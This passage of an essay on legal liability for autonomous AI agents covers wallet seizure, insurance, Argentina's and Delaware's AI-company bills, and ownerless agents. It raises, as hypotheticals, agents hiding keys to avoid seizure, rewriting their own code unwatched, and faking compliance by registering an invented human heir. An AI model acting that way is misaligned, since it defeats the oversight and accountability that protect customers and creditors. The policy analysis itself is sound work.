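Qu and colleagues propose giving an agent a limited legal identity, without human-like rights, so that a court could order it to stop doing something, fine it, or require it to carry insurance. They reject full personhood because people could use it to escape responsibility for harm. Instead, they would attach duties to the agent's assets, which a court could freeze or seize, and place remaining liability on anyone who materially enables the agent or profits from it, especially if required safeguards are missing.

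An agent's assets are easiest to seize if they are dollar-pegged tokens that the issuer can freeze or confiscate. To seize bitcoin, a court would need the secret key. Bayern suggests breaking into the computer to get it and, if this worked, sees no reason why a court could not hear a case against the software itself. Getting the key would be much harder if the agent ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

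In this case a seizure would recover $300, less than 2% of the loss. The agent would then stop for lack of money, so it could not earn the rest. Even if the court let it continue and took the whole surplus of $8 a day, the customer would wait more than six years for the money.

If each copy has its own wallet, a customer owed money by one copy could not easily collect it from the rest of the lineage, even if the other copies had plenty. Separate wallets divide the money much as separate companies do, even if nobody has incorporated anything. If all the copies share a wallet, a court can seize from it what one copy owes. Seizures could also select for agents that spend their earnings quickly or hide their keys, because those agents would lose less.

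Compulsory insurance would cover losses even when the agent's wallet is empty. Suppose a mistake like this one happens once in 100,000 invoices and costs an average of 18 cents an invoice, while the agent makes about 13 cents. A premium that covered the risk would leave the agent no profit, so it would have to improve its code, raise its price or close. Investors could also learn from the premium about a danger that years of accounts might not reveal. But somebody would have to check that every fork is insured.

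The second part of the proposal matters most when people take money out. After a year, an owner who collects $6 of the daily $8 has $2,190, while the agent has kept only $730 and may have spent it on children. Qu and colleagues would let the customer pursue that owner. The grandchild has no such owner, which leaves the people who "materially" enabled it, and that could mean anyone from the outsider to the host. A court or legislature would have to decide who counts before hosts and developers could know what they were risking.

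### Shield or target?

In 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for companies run by AI agents, which would not need human shareholders. One critic called the result "programmed impunity", because people would keep the gains while machines took the blame. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also objected to giving such companies legal status. A reply published by the president's office argued that legal personality becomes more useful as risk grows, because it identifies the assets creditors can claim.

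That is a good argument for a company with assets, but it doesn't help a customer whose debtor has $300 and no duty to hold more.

Reports differ on whether Argentina's original bill made a human responsible for an automated company. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) found that the bill left a human responsible for the company's debts, while iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) said that the bill did not require a responsible person. In August the government's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced that every automated company would need one. The wording was still under discussion, but the responsible person could be either a human or another company. Unless the final law prevents it, two automated companies might each name the other as the responsible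 person.

Delaware's proposal is more detailed. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft bill from June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC, which must have exactly one member, either a person or one of several kinds of Delaware company. At first, AICs could operate only in a supervised trial. The applicant must swear that it can terminate the agent, and customers must receive its name and contact details before they deal with the AIC.

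Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, so the draft also presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. A customer could therefore sue for fraud without proving that a program has a mind.

An AIC must hold a minimum amount of cash, set by the Secretary of State, and its assets must exceed its debts by more than that amount. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, the member loses limited liability if it leaves the company short of capital or uses the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. If the minimum were $10,000, an AIC that had only that much and suddenly owed $18,000 would fail the test. The member's protection might then depend on whether it put in more money.

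The same rule would make reproduction expensive. If each child had its own AIC, launching one would cost $10,120 instead of $120, and a parent with a surplus of $8 a day would need about three and a half years to save that much. An AIC cannot be a member of another AIC, so it could not directly own subsidiaries of the kind Maxwell described.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, object that Delaware's plan would in practice give an agent the rights of a corporation, and that such rights gradually lead to people losing power. They want a human in control of every AI system, a register of systems, and records of decisions that a court can read. Delaware's draft partly meets these demands by requiring a named member and records. It gives little protection to a member who follows the rules badly, but if the member is careful, victims could still bear part of a very large loss.

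None of these rules would apply to the grandchild unless somebody registered it. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, points out that regulators normally assume they can identify who makes decisions, compel that person to obey and act within a known territory. All three assumptions can fail for an anonymous agent on rented servers. As with signed code, registration would still help if hosts and customers refused unregistered agents.

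### When the owner dies

An agent can also lose its owner long after an ordinary launch. Hu and Fangting describe three ways this could happen: the owner dies, loses the secret key, or is a DAO whose members stop taking part. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change. An invoice agent whose owner had died could keep sending $6 a day to a wallet nobody could open. Nobody would be watching for mistakes, and if the agent could change its own code, it might gradually become very different from the program its owner launched.

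Hu and Fangting compare agents that nobody runs to feral animals. The owner of a domestic animal is generally responsible for the damage it does, but the victims of a feral animal usually bear the loss themselves.

Their remedy is a fictional technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 2035, which requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir:

1. The owner names an heir and can later choose a different one.
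2. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent.
3. If the heir does not, people who have proved that they are human vote on a new owner.
4. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a jointly governed commons.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat it. A thief could bribe witnesses to report a living owner dead and take over the agent. Someone who held a dead owner's key could suppress the report and keep collecting the money. Worst of all, an heir to a valuable agent would have a reason to kill its owner. They suggest requiring several independent witnesses, a period for the supposedly dead owner to object, and a delay before the transfer. These measures bring back the kinds of institutions blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

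An agent might also comply only on paper. It could hire people to pass the identity checks and register an invented human as its heir, in effect inheriting itself. A victim who looked up the owner would find the name of a person who doesn't exist.

The standard might not help the customer who lost $18,000. Voters could choose an owner for the grandchild, but few people would want an agent that came with such a debt. Hu and Fangting leave open whether an heir may refuse. They also concede that compliance would be voluntary, so a fork could leave the standard out of its code.
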